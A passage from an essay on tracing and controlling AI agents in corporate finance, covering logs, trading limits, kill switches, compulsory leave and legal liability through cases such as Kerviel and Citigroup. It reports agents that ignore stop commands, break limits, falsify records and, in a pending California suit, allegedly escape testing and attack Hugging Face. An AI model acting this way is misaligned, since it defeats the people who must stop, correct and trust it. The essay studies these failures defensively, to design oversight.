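The protocol misses agents whose models run on private computers. For other agents, it depends on model companies keeping logs, searching them honestly and not warning the customer. Chocron and colleagues assume companies will do all of this, but a company may hesitate to expose a paying customer, and a company in another country may ignore the request. An offender who knows which companies cooperate can use one that doesn't.

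The agent must also still be active for the authority to plant a canary. If it acted once and stopped, the authority has to rely on something distinctive that the agent read at the time, such as an order number on the victim's website. Such text counts as an exact canary if it is long enough and unique within the search window. The model company must also have kept its logs from that day.

If the search leads to a company's account, the company has to use its own tokens to identify the person. It can match the provider's records to a person only if it records the model provider's session number beside the names in its token. Otherwise, the provider can show that one of the company's agents read the code, but the company can't tell whose agent it was.

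### From whose agent to whose intention

Tokens and canaries can establish whose agent acted, but they provide little evidence of what that person wanted, which also affects who has to answer for the act. A token would contain the same names whether the employee had asked for €10 million or €40 million.

To tell them apart, the company has to keep everything people can use to steer the agent. It should save every version of the standing instructions, with the time of each change and the login used to make it, and record which version was in force for each action. This history would have shown when the line "Don't stand down" was added to MJ Rathbun's personality file, and whether the operator or the agent wrote it.

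When several people instruct an agent, the company can borrow from the trading rules and decide in advance how to choose the person with primary responsibility. But it should record the others' names too. If the record holds only one name, a dishonest analyst could phrase her request so that the record names her manager instead of her.

Keeping all of this intrudes on people's privacy. People tell an assistant things they wouldn't put in a ledger, such as why they need Friday off or what they think of their manager. The agent may also have read customers' letters. A company that stores everything for years creates a detailed record of its staff that a thief could steal or a vindictive manager could search.

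Removing personal details from logs afterwards is difficult. Chocron and colleagues published most of their data but withheld the conversation logs of their hacking agents, because a few contained personal information that the researchers couldn't remove without distorting the data. Those agents were only solving exercises in an isolated test environment, and logs from an office would contain far more personal information.

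In a canary search, the model company limits the intrusion by running the search itself and not showing the authority unrelated conversations. But the same method could identify whose agent had read a leaked document or a dissident's website. Chocron and colleagues want only authorized parties to make requests, and want every request logged and reviewed, but how well these safeguards work depends on the institution that authorizes those parties.

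Regulators have faced a similar trade-off. The FCA found the names of individual decision-makers useful, but decided that trading venues need not collect them for every trade, partly because the requirement may have discouraged foreign firms from trading in Britain. If the FCA needs a name, it can ask the firm that made the trade. The consultation paper *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2025) also proposed dropping the fields for the country of the branch that supervised the decision-maker. The FCA had used these fields in some inquiries, but too rarely to justify the cost.

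A company can likewise keep the sensitive material in one place and open it only when there is a reason. The names in the token, the amount and the version of the instructions take up little space and reveal little about anyone's private life, so the company can keep them for longer than the five years John Rusnak hid his trading losses. It can keep the standing instructions just as long, since they are short and concern work. Full conversations deserve more protection, so the company could keep them only for agents that can move money or change accounts, and require two people from outside the department to approve each search.

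The company also has to decide when to delete the conversations. Deleting them after a year may destroy the only evidence of intent in a slow fraud. A stored code calculated from the deleted text could later prove that somebody's copy was genuine, but it couldn't restore the text. Keeping the conversations for several years seems worth the intrusion for an agent that can spend millions, provided the staff know about it, but not for one that summarizes meetings. Recording everything could make tracing harder if employees move their work to private agents that the company can't see.

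In the treasury example, the auditor finds four purchases of €10 million on the trading platform, each by a different sub-agent. All four tokens name the analyst and her treasury agent, so he knows whose agent bought the euros. She says she asked for €10 million and the agent placed the order four times by mistake. But the history of the agent's standing instructions shows that at 8:40, twenty minutes before the first purchase, somebody using her login added an instruction to split €40 million among four sub-agents and enter enough supplier bills to match. Unless someone else was using her login, she can't blame a malfunction. If the company had kept only the tokens, the auditor could not have disproved her story.

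## Limits, compulsory leave and rotation

A company can stop some forbidden actions without knowing who intended them, which it may never be able to tell from tokens and logs. A limit on order size works equally well against a typing error, a malfunctioning agent and a fraud. Compulsory leave interrupts a person's work, whether or not it is honest, and lets a colleague see what happens while that person is away.

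### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the trader had created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

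The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had used a price of −1 for the index. The field the trader looked at therefore showed the expected number, −58,000,000. According to the FCA's notice on Citigroup, other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in one box, with only the first 18 lines visible. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which fined the bank alongside the FCA, counted 65 hard blocks among them. A hard block, or hard limit, stops an order, and the trader can't override it. The other 646 were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed with one click, without scrolling. A second box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

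| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders before they left the desk's system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

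Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after sending it. Several European indexes fell sharply for a few minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. It might have lost far more if the trader hadn't chosen a program that spread the sales over the whole day. The two fines came to about £62 million.

The hard blocks failed to stop the whole basket because they applied a $2 billion limit to each stock separately, and the average order was about $1.3 billion. London had no hard limit on the basket's total, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the error.

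Another control had become too loose. It suspended sales of a stock once the price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that limit from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the error.

This was an honest mistake, but the FCA notes that a hard limit on the total also reduces the risk of someone deliberately abusing the order system to commit a crime. Warnings do little to stop such a person and may even give them an excuse, because they could plausibly say they didn't read 711 warnings.

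A limit that catches errors can still be much too high to catch fraud. Citigroup's new total limit in London was $4 billion, the same as in New York. It would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it would still have allowed an unauthorized bet of $3.9 billion, which is 67 times the sale the trader meant to make that morning.

### Who controls a limit

American brokers have had to set limits of this kind since the SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers that trade on an exchange or let customers trade there under the broker's identifier. These brokers must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total of credit or capital. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders.

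The rule puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The customer trades in the broker's name, so a customer who could change the limit would be deciding how much risk the broker carries. An employee whose agent trades in the company's name is in the same position, and should not be able to change the limit either.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers firms that trade by algorithm, is more detailed. Its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Unlike the American rule, it also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. Britain kept a version of the regulation, including the kill switch, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains.

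Firms sometimes have good reasons to exceed a limit. The European text allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management department verifies the trade and a designated person authorizes it. A trader who wants an exception therefore has to convince two other parties.

Exceptions to limits tend to become permanent. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of what its examiners have found at American brokers, lists firms that raised limits during the day without requiring approval, or didn't make sure that temporary increases ended. Some relied on several separate controls and never looked at them together. Others let an exchange set their limits, and a company that accepts the default limits in an AI vendor's product would be making much the same mistake.

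FINRA also describes a way to make soft warnings more useful. Staff who release an order after a warning write down why, and a supervisor reviews the reasons separately. This wouldn't stop a dishonest employee, but she would have to write a false reason, which is harder to explain away than having clicked past a warning.

### Limits for agents

A company can apply the same kinds of limit to AI agents. The figures below are invented for the treasury analyst's agents.

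| Limit | Example | How a dishonest principal might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | €10 million of euro purchases a quarter | Split the purchase among several agents |
| Rate | Ten orders an hour | Make a few false entries a day for months |
| Counterparties | Approved banks and suppliers only | Add an invented supplier to the approved list |
| Permissions | May place orders, but can't create supplier bills | Use a colleague's agent that can create them |

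The value limit has the same weakness that let most of Citigroup's basket through, because it restricts each part but not the total. The company should therefore set one limit for each principal, covering all the agents and sub-agents that act for that person. European supervisors took a similar approach to human traders. CEBS's *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* require banks to set and enforce a limit on what each trader can buy and sell, according to the summary in MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010).

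A running total can still fail when several agents act at once. If four sub-agents check a shared limit of €10 million before any of them has bought anything, each finds the whole amount available. The trading platform can prevent this by reserving the money before it sends an order. It accepts a new order only if

purchases already made + amounts reserved for pending orders + new order ≤ limit

The first agent's order reserves the full €10 million, so the platform rejects the other three. The European regulation similarly requires trading firms to count orders toward their limits as soon as they send them.

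The total must also come from records that the principal can't change, because Jérôme Kerviel got around his desk's limit by recording fictitious sales. In October 2007 the desk exceeded the limit by €10 million because of positions in three stocks that he hadn't hidden. Kerviel confirmed the breach in reply to an email from the risk department, and according to Société Générale's inspectors, his manager didn't look into the cause. A week later, his hidden position in index futures reached €30 billion. A limit based on orders that reached the exchange would have been much harder for him to get around, because the fictitious sales never went there.

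Rate limits are good at stopping an agent that has gone out of control. The European regulation requires firms to count how often an algorithm repeats a strategy and to switch it off after a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on. But a rate limit is unlikely to stop a patient fraudster. McCallum's suggested threshold of ten orders an hour would allow 80 in an eight-hour day without anyone's approval, and Kerviel's fictitious trades averaged fewer than two a day.

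A model may not follow a limit written into its instructions. A limit in the harness (Reid and colleagues' term for the software around the model) is better, but only if the principal can't edit it. The safest place for a limit is the system that receives the order, such as the trading platform or the bank, because every agent has to go through that system, whoever wrote its instructions.

The kill switch should also work from outside the agent. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop, so a message to the agent isn't a reliable way to stop it. The company must be able to revoke the agent's credentials, stop its sub-agents, and cancel its queued orders and scheduled tasks. Anyone who notices a problem could be allowed to stop an agent, but only a designated person other than its principal should be able to restart it.

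Stopping an agent can do damage too. If an agent is stopped after buying half of a hedge, the company remains exposed on the other half until somebody buys the rest. European firms must plan for this by arranging other ways to manage the orders and positions left after a shutdown. A kill switch also can't reverse what an agent has already done, just as Citigroup couldn't recall the $1.4 billion of shares it had sold.

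### Two weeks away

Limits don't catch false entries that stay below them. Banks have an older control for those, compulsory leave. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) tells American banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The accompanying letter mentioned recent large trading losses from illegal activity and gave the reason for the rule: "most frauds or embezzlements require the continual presence of the wrongdoer".

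According to an examination manual from the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, an embezzler usually has to be present to manipulate the records and answer questions from customers and colleagues. The passage is quoted on the website BankersOnline.

Kerviel's 947 fictitious trades averaged roughly one and a half every working day over about two and a half years. He also had to cancel and replace most of them in time, and staff kept asking him questions. The inspectors thought this probably added a lot to his work, which seems right.

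Unsurprisingly, Kerviel avoided vacations. The head of his department formally raised his reluctance to take leave four times, in February and November 2007 and in his annual appraisals for 2006 and 2007. Kerviel repeatedly cited his father's death, and the manager accepted this. The explanation may have been true, which is why a compulsory leave rule shouldn't depend on a manager's judgment of it. The bank could have locked him out for two weeks without deciding whether to believe him.

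John Rusnak went on vacation, but Allfirst let him keep trading from his computer. Bushe, writing in the *Irish Echo*, quotes the investigators' conclusion that this destroyed the value of the two-week rule. The Federal Reserve had warned about the problem in its guidance more than five years before the fraud came out. Under that guidance, banks must cut off remote access during the absence, and nobody else may carry out the absent employee's instructions.

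The length of the absence matters as well. Suppose a fraudster has to renew a false entry every 30 days, about as often as Rusnak had to replace an invented option, and goes away for 14 days at a random time. The chance that the entry expires while he is away is 14/30, or about 47 percent. If he has five such entries that expire on unrelated dates, the chance that at least one expires is

1 − (16/30)⁵ ≈ 96%

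But a fraudster who knows his vacation dates can renew all his false entries the day before he leaves. The Federal Reserve therefore says the absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and another employee must do the absent person's daily work. The second requirement is probably more important. If the work waits until the employee returns, the bank learns very little, but a colleague who has to do it may notice an odd entry before it expires.

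### When the agent stays behind

An AI agent can do both jobs that used to keep a fraudster at the office. The treasury analyst could leave it a standing instruction to check every morning for invented supplier bills about to fall due and postpone them, and it could also answer colleagues' questions about the bills. She could then take two weeks' leave without logging in, and the company's records would show that she had followed the leave policy.

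Managers would also lose a warning sign. Refusing leave looks suspicious partly because concealment takes so much work, but an employee whose agent does that work can take all her leave. Objecting when anyone else wants to run her agent might be a better sign, although an honest employee who has spent months setting one up may object too.

The Federal Reserve's ban on carrying out an absent employee's instructions covers this case almost exactly. Its guidance dates from 1996 and presumably had helpful colleagues in mind, but an agent with standing instructions does the same thing. So the company has to suspend the employee's access to the agent and stop the agent from working on her old instructions:

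1. Suspend her login and all tokens that name her, including any approvals she can give by phone.
2. Save a copy of the agent's instructions, memory and pending tasks where she can't change it.
3. Stop the agent, its sub-agents and its scheduled tasks.
4. Have a colleague do the work with an agent that runs on the company's standard instructions, and send all questions about it to the colleague.
5. Continue until the pending entries have fallen due, and confirm any later ones with the other party.

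Handing her agent to the colleague unchanged isn't enough. If the agent still has the instruction to postpone the bills, it will keep postponing them, and the records will now show the colleague's name.

The company can connect the saved copy to a duplicate of the ledger, give it two weeks of ordinary data and see what it tries to do. No bank could have run this test on Rusnak. If the copy tries to postpone €30 million of bills that the purchasing department has never heard of, the colleague has something to investigate. A clean result proves less, because she may have been postponing the bills by hand. If so, they will start to fall due while she is away.

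Companies will dislike this, since one attraction of agents is that work continues while people are on vacation. They can limit the disruption by following the Federal Reserve's approach, which asks banks to identify their sensitive positions first and applies the rule only to those. An agent that drafts newsletters can keep running, but one that can move money or change accounting records should not do so on the absent employee's instructions. The company can also suspend someone's access for a few days without notice, which gives her no time to prepare and is much easier than sending her on a surprise vacation.

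### A new agent for the same person

McCallum proposes a version of compulsory leave for the agents themselves. Just as traders have to take time off, a company could periodically purge an agent's memory to stop it from accumulating "too many evolved behaviors", or replace the agent with a new one that continues the work.

Purging an agent's memory makes some sense if the agent is the problem. A mistaken note about how to record a certain kind of order could affect hundreds of later entries, and a purge would remove it. The purge would also remove useful notes, such as which supplier always sends its bills late.

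Purging an agent's memory wouldn't help much if the pressure to break a limit comes from the person giving the instructions. The portfolio agents that Ling, Han and Wang tested began to break their limit once no permitted trade could meet the target. A new agent with an empty memory and the same impossible target would probably break the limit too.

A purge may help a dishonest principal. The agent's memory could contain the only record that she asked for invented bills, and a routine purge would destroy it on a schedule she could learn. She could then give the new agent the same instruction. The company should therefore copy the memory and instructions to storage she can't reach before any purge or replacement, and keep the copies for as long as it keeps other evidence of intent.

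Rotating the people is more useful than rotating the agents. The Federal Reserve accepts a rotation of assignments in place of a vacation, and suggests continuous rotation for smaller banks that would find required absences a burden. In the treasury, the analyst could swap duties with a colleague every six months. The colleague would set up the agent again from the company's standard instructions and confirm the open entries with suppliers before taking responsibility for them. However, people take time to learn a new job and may miss things an experienced colleague would notice.

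### Evidence that leave and limits work

The best-known figures on leave come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that collects cases from its members. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. A typical fraud went undetected for 12 months, so one compulsory absence a year would usually have occurred while the fraud was under way.

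According to the accounting firm Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the median fraud loss was 49 percent lower at organizations with job rotation and mandatory vacations than at those without them. This doesn't show that leave cut losses in half, because organizations that require leave probably have other good controls as well. In the same data, a formal code of conduct went with a 50 percent lower median loss, yet a written code seems unlikely to reduce fraud as much as barring employees from their work for two weeks.

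The comparison also includes only discovered frauds, which can distort it. Suppose two companies each suffer three frauds, of $50,000, $150,000 and $500,000. The first has no leave policy and discovers only the two larger ones, so its median loss is $325,000. The second requires leave and discovers all three, so its median is $150,000. That is 54 percent lower, although both companies lost the same amount. Discovering the small fraud is a benefit of leave, but the percentage seems to measure a reduction in losses.

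The ACFE reports that cases involving an employee who refused to take vacations had a median loss of $250,000, more than twice the overall median. This fits the idea that concealment needs constant attention, and Kerviel is an extreme example. A manager can't use the figure to estimate how likely it is that a particular employee who never takes a day off is stealing, because the data leave out honest employees who don't take vacations.

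The evidence on limits comes mainly from individual cases. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders after the trader had dismissed every warning that could be dismissed, which is strong evidence that hard limits stop errors better than warnings do. There is less evidence that limits stop fraud. Kerviel got around his desk's limit, and at UBS nobody did anything specific about two of the four breaches in the summer of 2011. But staff checked those limits after the trade, and a limit that rejects the order beforehand doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Regulation doesn't guarantee that firms have such limits. The law firm CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2026) reports that the FCA found significant variation in how well trading firms complied with the regulation on algorithms.

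In the treasury example, the trading platform applies a single €10 million limit to all the agents that act for the analyst. It fills the first sub-agent's order and rejects the other three, so she can't make her €30 million bet, whatever she has told the agents. The next quarter, the real bills come to only €6 million. She buys €10 million anyway, invents €4 million of bills, and has her agent postpone them each time they fall due. The €10 million purchase is within the limit, so the platform allows it. But when she goes on leave, the company suspends her access, stops her agent and gives the work to a colleague. On the fourth day, the first invented bill falls due, and the colleague calls the purchasing department to ask where to send the money.

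## Who answers when an agent acted

Even if a phone call exposes the treasury analyst's invented bills, somebody still has to decide who pays for the damage and whether anyone committed a crime. "The agent did it" is a poor excuse for a company sued by an outsider, or for an employee who ordered the act. It works best for an employee who asked only for a result and can plausibly say she never knew how the agent achieved it.

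### What the person meant

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove both what the defendant did and her state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template many American states have borrowed from, ranks states of mind in four levels.

| Level | What it requires | How the analyst might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wanted it to happen | She tells the agent to invent €30 million of bills |
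| Knowledge | She was practically certain it would happen | She sets a target that honest hedging can't reach, after seeing the agent invent bills every time she did so before |
| Recklessness | She knew of a serious risk and ignored it without good reason | She has seen the agent invent a bill once, sets the target anyway and doesn't look at the ledger |
| Negligence | She should have noticed the risk | It never occurs to her to ask how the agent met the target |

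Fraud usually requires an intent to deceive, although some American courts accept reckless indifference to the truth. Negligence might get the analyst fired or sued, but it wouldn't normally be fraud.

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who gets someone unsuspecting to commit a crime is guilty as if she had committed it herself. In the textbook case, a poisoner gives a nurse a bottle labeled as medicine, the nurse unknowingly kills a patient with it, and only the poisoner is guilty of murder. A court may not need this doctrine for an AI agent, because the law doesn't treat software as a person. The court can treat the agent as a tool, like a forged rubber stamp, without asking what the agent knew.

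However, innocent agency makes the analyst responsible for the agent's act only if she had the guilty state of mind herself. If she asks a human clerk for better results and he invents bills on his own initiative, he has committed fraud whether or not she knew. If an agent does the same without her knowledge, there may be €30 million of false bills and nobody guilty of a crime. She also can't be charged with conspiring with the agent, because conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people.

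A vague instruction therefore leaves real doubt, because even the worst model in the tests by Li, Fung and colleagues didn't break the rules in every run. An analyst who had read the results still couldn't be practically certain that her agent would break them on a given day.

Repetition makes her position worse. Suppose the agent falsifies something in 25 percent of months, independently, and she sets the same impossible target every month. The chance of at least one false entry in a year is

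1 − 0.75¹² ≈ 97%

She can be almost sure that the agent will cheat at some point without being sure that it will cheat in any particular month. A court might not count that as knowledge of the specific false entry she is charged with. A car maker can be certain that some of its cars will kill people, but nobody thinks it intends those deaths. The prosecutor would have a stronger case by showing that she saw the first false bill and kept quiet.

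### Kerviel's vague mandate

Jérôme Kerviel argued that his bank had never clearly defined his job. An employee with a loosely instructed agent would make a similar argument. A Paris appeal court rejected Kerviel's argument in October 2012, and France's highest court set out its reasoning in Cour de cassation (2014).

Kerviel had no written mandate, which the French banking regulator had criticized. But his annual appraisals described his job, and none of them mentioned betting on the market. He had signed a statement promising to follow the desk's trading manual, and saying he hadn't read it did not help him. The whole desk received an email whenever it exceeded its €125 million limit. He also claimed not to know what his mandate was, yet kept referring to it in his own defense.

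The judges found that his managers had tolerated bets closed within the day only up to 300 to 500 futures contracts, worth perhaps €30 million to €50 million, and that this couldn't excuse positions of several billion that he held for weeks. He also argued that a mild warning in 2005, over an unauthorized €15 million position in shares of the insurer Allianz, had encouraged him. The judges pointed out that his managers had left the €500,000 profit out of his bonus calculation and told him he could be fired if he did it again.

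The most damaging evidence was that Kerviel had hidden his positions. He told the investigating judge that if he hadn't hidden them, somebody would probably have made him close them, which made it hard for him to claim he thought he had permission.

An investigator can use the same kinds of evidence against someone who gave an agent a vague goal. The analyst's message may ask only for better results, but the company's policy forbids currency bets and her appraisal describes her job as hedging. If she also deleted the agent's notes or had it answer an auditor with invented bills, she'd have trouble explaining why she hid something she thought was allowed. This evidence won't help much against someone who hid nothing and never checked what the agent was doing.

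### Fraud without false accounting

Kweku Adoboli's trial in London shows that making a false record doesn't automatically make someone guilty of every offense that involves false records. According to Fox Business' *Ex-UBS rogue trader Adoboli tries again for appeal*, he admitted at trial to exceeding his limits and entering fictitious trades to hide his risk. He argued that he did this to make money for UBS and that his conduct fit the bank's culture.

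On November 20, 2012, the jury convicted Kweku Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position. The BBC's *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss* reports that the jurors convicted him of the second fraud by a majority and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The FCA, which banned him from the industry in 2015, records sentences of four and seven years, served at the same time.

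Fraud and false accounting require different aims. Someone who dishonestly abuses a position of trust can be guilty of fraud if he intends to expose his employer to a risk of loss, even if he doesn't expect to gain. City AM's *Guilty* reports that the false accounting counts accused Adoboli of acting "with a view to gain for himself or another". The Financial Times took the acquittals to mean that the jury thought he wasn't after personal gain, according to KUNC's *Former UBS Trader Who Lost Billions Is Convicted* (2012).

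That is a reasonable guess, but the charge also covered a gain for someone else, and Adoboli said he was trying to make money for UBS. The jurors may instead have doubted that he was dishonest on those counts. His solicitors say in Bark & Co's *R v Kweku Adoboli* that they argued he kept profits off the books to offset the desk's future costs, without dishonesty or any intent to gain personally. English juries don't give reasons, so nobody can know which explanation is right. The Court of Appeal had no doubts about the fraud convictions and called the case against him "overwhelming", according to The Independent's *Rogue trader Kweku Adoboli sentenced to prison loses appeal bid*.

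If Adoboli had used an agent to enter the fictitious trades, the prosecutor would still have had to prove the same aims, plus a link between him and the entries. He admitted making the entries, so using an agent would have made little difference to his case.

### Who bears the loss

The only criminal in a case does not always have to pay for all the damage. The 2012 appeal judgment nevertheless ordered Kerviel to repay the whole €4.9 billion. The judges found that the bank's failure to supervise him for more than a year had helped cause the loss, but they believed the law didn't let them reduce what a deliberate offender owed.

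In March 2014, the Cour de cassation upheld Jérôme Kerviel's conviction but set aside the damages award. It held that when several people's faults contribute to a loss, each is liable for a share, which the trial judges decide. The lawyer Éric Dezeuze explained in *Faute contre fraude* (La Semaine Juridique, 2016) that this reversed a rule that a victim's carelessness could not reduce the damages for a deliberate property offense.

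In September 2016, an appeal court in Versailles fixed the loss at €4,915,610,154 and ordered Kerviel to pay €1 million, about 0.02 percent of it. The court found him "partially responsible" (Euronews, *French court cuts damages owed by rogue trader Jerome Kerviel*, 2016) and said that the bank's faults had played a "major and decisive role" (Mediapart's translation, in *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank*).

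In *Kerviel case* (2016), Societe Generale admitted weaknesses but maintained that its controls had failed because of Kerviel's deliberate fraud. The Versailles judges instead attributed the weaknesses to management choices that put profitable risk-taking first. The bank is right about some controls, since Kerviel forged documents to get past them. But it had no check on cancelled trades, and it can hardly blame him for that gap.

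The bank's faults helped Kerviel much less when he challenged his dismissal. In Cour de cassation (2021), the court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the bank's serious control failures had made the fraud possible but did not make his misconduct less serious. The bank had dismissed him for the gravest category of misconduct, which requires intent to harm the employer. The Paris appeal judges found no proof of such intent. They thought he had acted for his own advantage, including his career, and that this was enough to dismiss him without compensation.

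A company whose employee hides behind an agent could therefore successfully defend dismissing her and still recover very little money, at least in France. A court could treat a password known to five people and a failure to keep the agent's logs as the company's own faults. Courts elsewhere may still refuse to reduce what a deliberate wrongdoer owes, as French criminal courts did before 2014. The difference matters less in practice than it seems, because no employee could repay €4.9 billion.

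### The supervisor

Kerviel's manager had access to the system where Kerviel entered his trades. The manager told the trial court that he didn't use it to check transactions because he didn't know how. He had received two hours of training, and described himself as "a bit lost" among the software and its vocabulary. He told the appeal court that he had regarded 2007 as a training period. His superior admitted that the manager lacked trading experience.

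Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is meant to prevent this kind of confusion by assigning responsibilities in advance. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to hold individual executives to account for decisions spread across committees. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

A regulator must approve the people in a firm's most senior jobs, and each of them has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for that part of the business. It can penalize that manager if it proves that he or she didn't take the steps someone in the job could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do serious harm, including people who approve or monitor trading algorithms.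 The firm must confirm every year that these staff are fit for their jobs.

A written statement of who supervised Nick Leeson would have made it much harder for two of his managers at Barings to each assume that the other was in charge of him, though it wouldn't have made his managers competent.

A company could do something similar for its AI agents by keeping a register of every agent that can move money or change accounts, with a named owner for each. The owner would receive the agent's alerts, approve changes to its permissions and decide whether to restart it after a problem. The owner should be someone other than the employee who directs the agent, perhaps her manager.

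Naming an owner also weakens the excuse of ignorance. An employee can still say that she didn't know what the agent was doing, but if she is its named owner, she had a duty to find out. The company only has to prove that she failed to take reasonable care, not that she wanted the false entries. The owner therefore has a reason to check on the agent before anything goes wrong.

The objection to the register is that companies will use it to choose a scapegoat. An owner who can't read the logs, stop the agent or change its instructions has no real control over it. An owner with too many agents doesn't either. Someone who owns 200 agents that each need 15 minutes of attention a week would have to spend 50 hours a week on them, which is more than most people work. Executives would also have an incentive to put a junior employee's name on the riskiest agents.

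I think this is a good reason to design the register carefully, but not to do without one. Even without a formal regime, a bank can put someone in charge who lacks the skills to check the work, as happened with Kerviel's manager. A company could require each owner to show once a year that they can read the agent's instructions and shut the agent down. It should also name the executive who decides how many agents each owner gets. If that executive refuses an owner's request for more time or better tools, the company should keep the request, because the owner may later need it to prove that they took reasonable steps.

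### The firm and its chatbot

An outsider harmed by a company's AI agent usually doesn't have to prove what any employee intended. In Britain, America and other common-law countries, an employer is generally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it had forbidden them. A company is also liable for careless use of its equipment. So the outsider usually has a claim against the company, whether a court compares the agent to an employee or to a machine.

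The best-known case is a small one from November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, a customer could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied six days after the first purchase. The airline refused, because its policy didn't allow requests after the trip, and pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy.

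In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline didn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. It had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

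Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal member summarized this as implying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many people remember the case for the phrase "separate legal entity" and mistakenly attribute it to the airline.

The decision is good evidence of how a court might treat a consumer's claim, but it is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. A legal commentary, also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls it an incremental development, since earlier law already dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. Nobody at Air Canada had used the chatbot to hide anything. The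 tribunal didn't have to decide whether an employee had caused the wrong answer, because the airline was responsible for its website in any case.

### California removes the excuse

California lawmakers acted without waiting for a court to accept the argument. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, announced on October 13, 2025, that the governor had signed Krell's bill, AB 316. The bill became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and took effect on January 1, 2026.

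Under the section, civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or entity.

Those exceptions came partly from a dispute over the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that a defendant could lose the right to present any evidence about an AI system. A September 2 amendment clarified which defenses and evidence remain available.

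If the analyst's false ledger misleads a lender, and the lender sues her and her employer in California, neither can use the defense that the agent acted alone. The employer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent told to hedge would invent suppliers, but that argument gets weaker as researchers publish more examples of agents falsifying records. The employer could also blame the analyst, and she could blame the missing controls, but neither could assign part of the blame to the agent, because it isn't a person or entity in the ordinary legal sense.

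The law is therefore narrower than its summary suggests. A defendant cannot use the agent's autonomy as an excuse in itself, but can still use many of the same facts to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The law also covers only civil claims. A prosecutor who charges the analyst with fraud still has to prove intent, and the analyst can still say that the agent acted without her knowledge.

### California's suit against OpenAI

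A pending case may test how far a company is responsible for agents that nobody told to do harm. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state claims that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

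Bonta doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and gave investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages.

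OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

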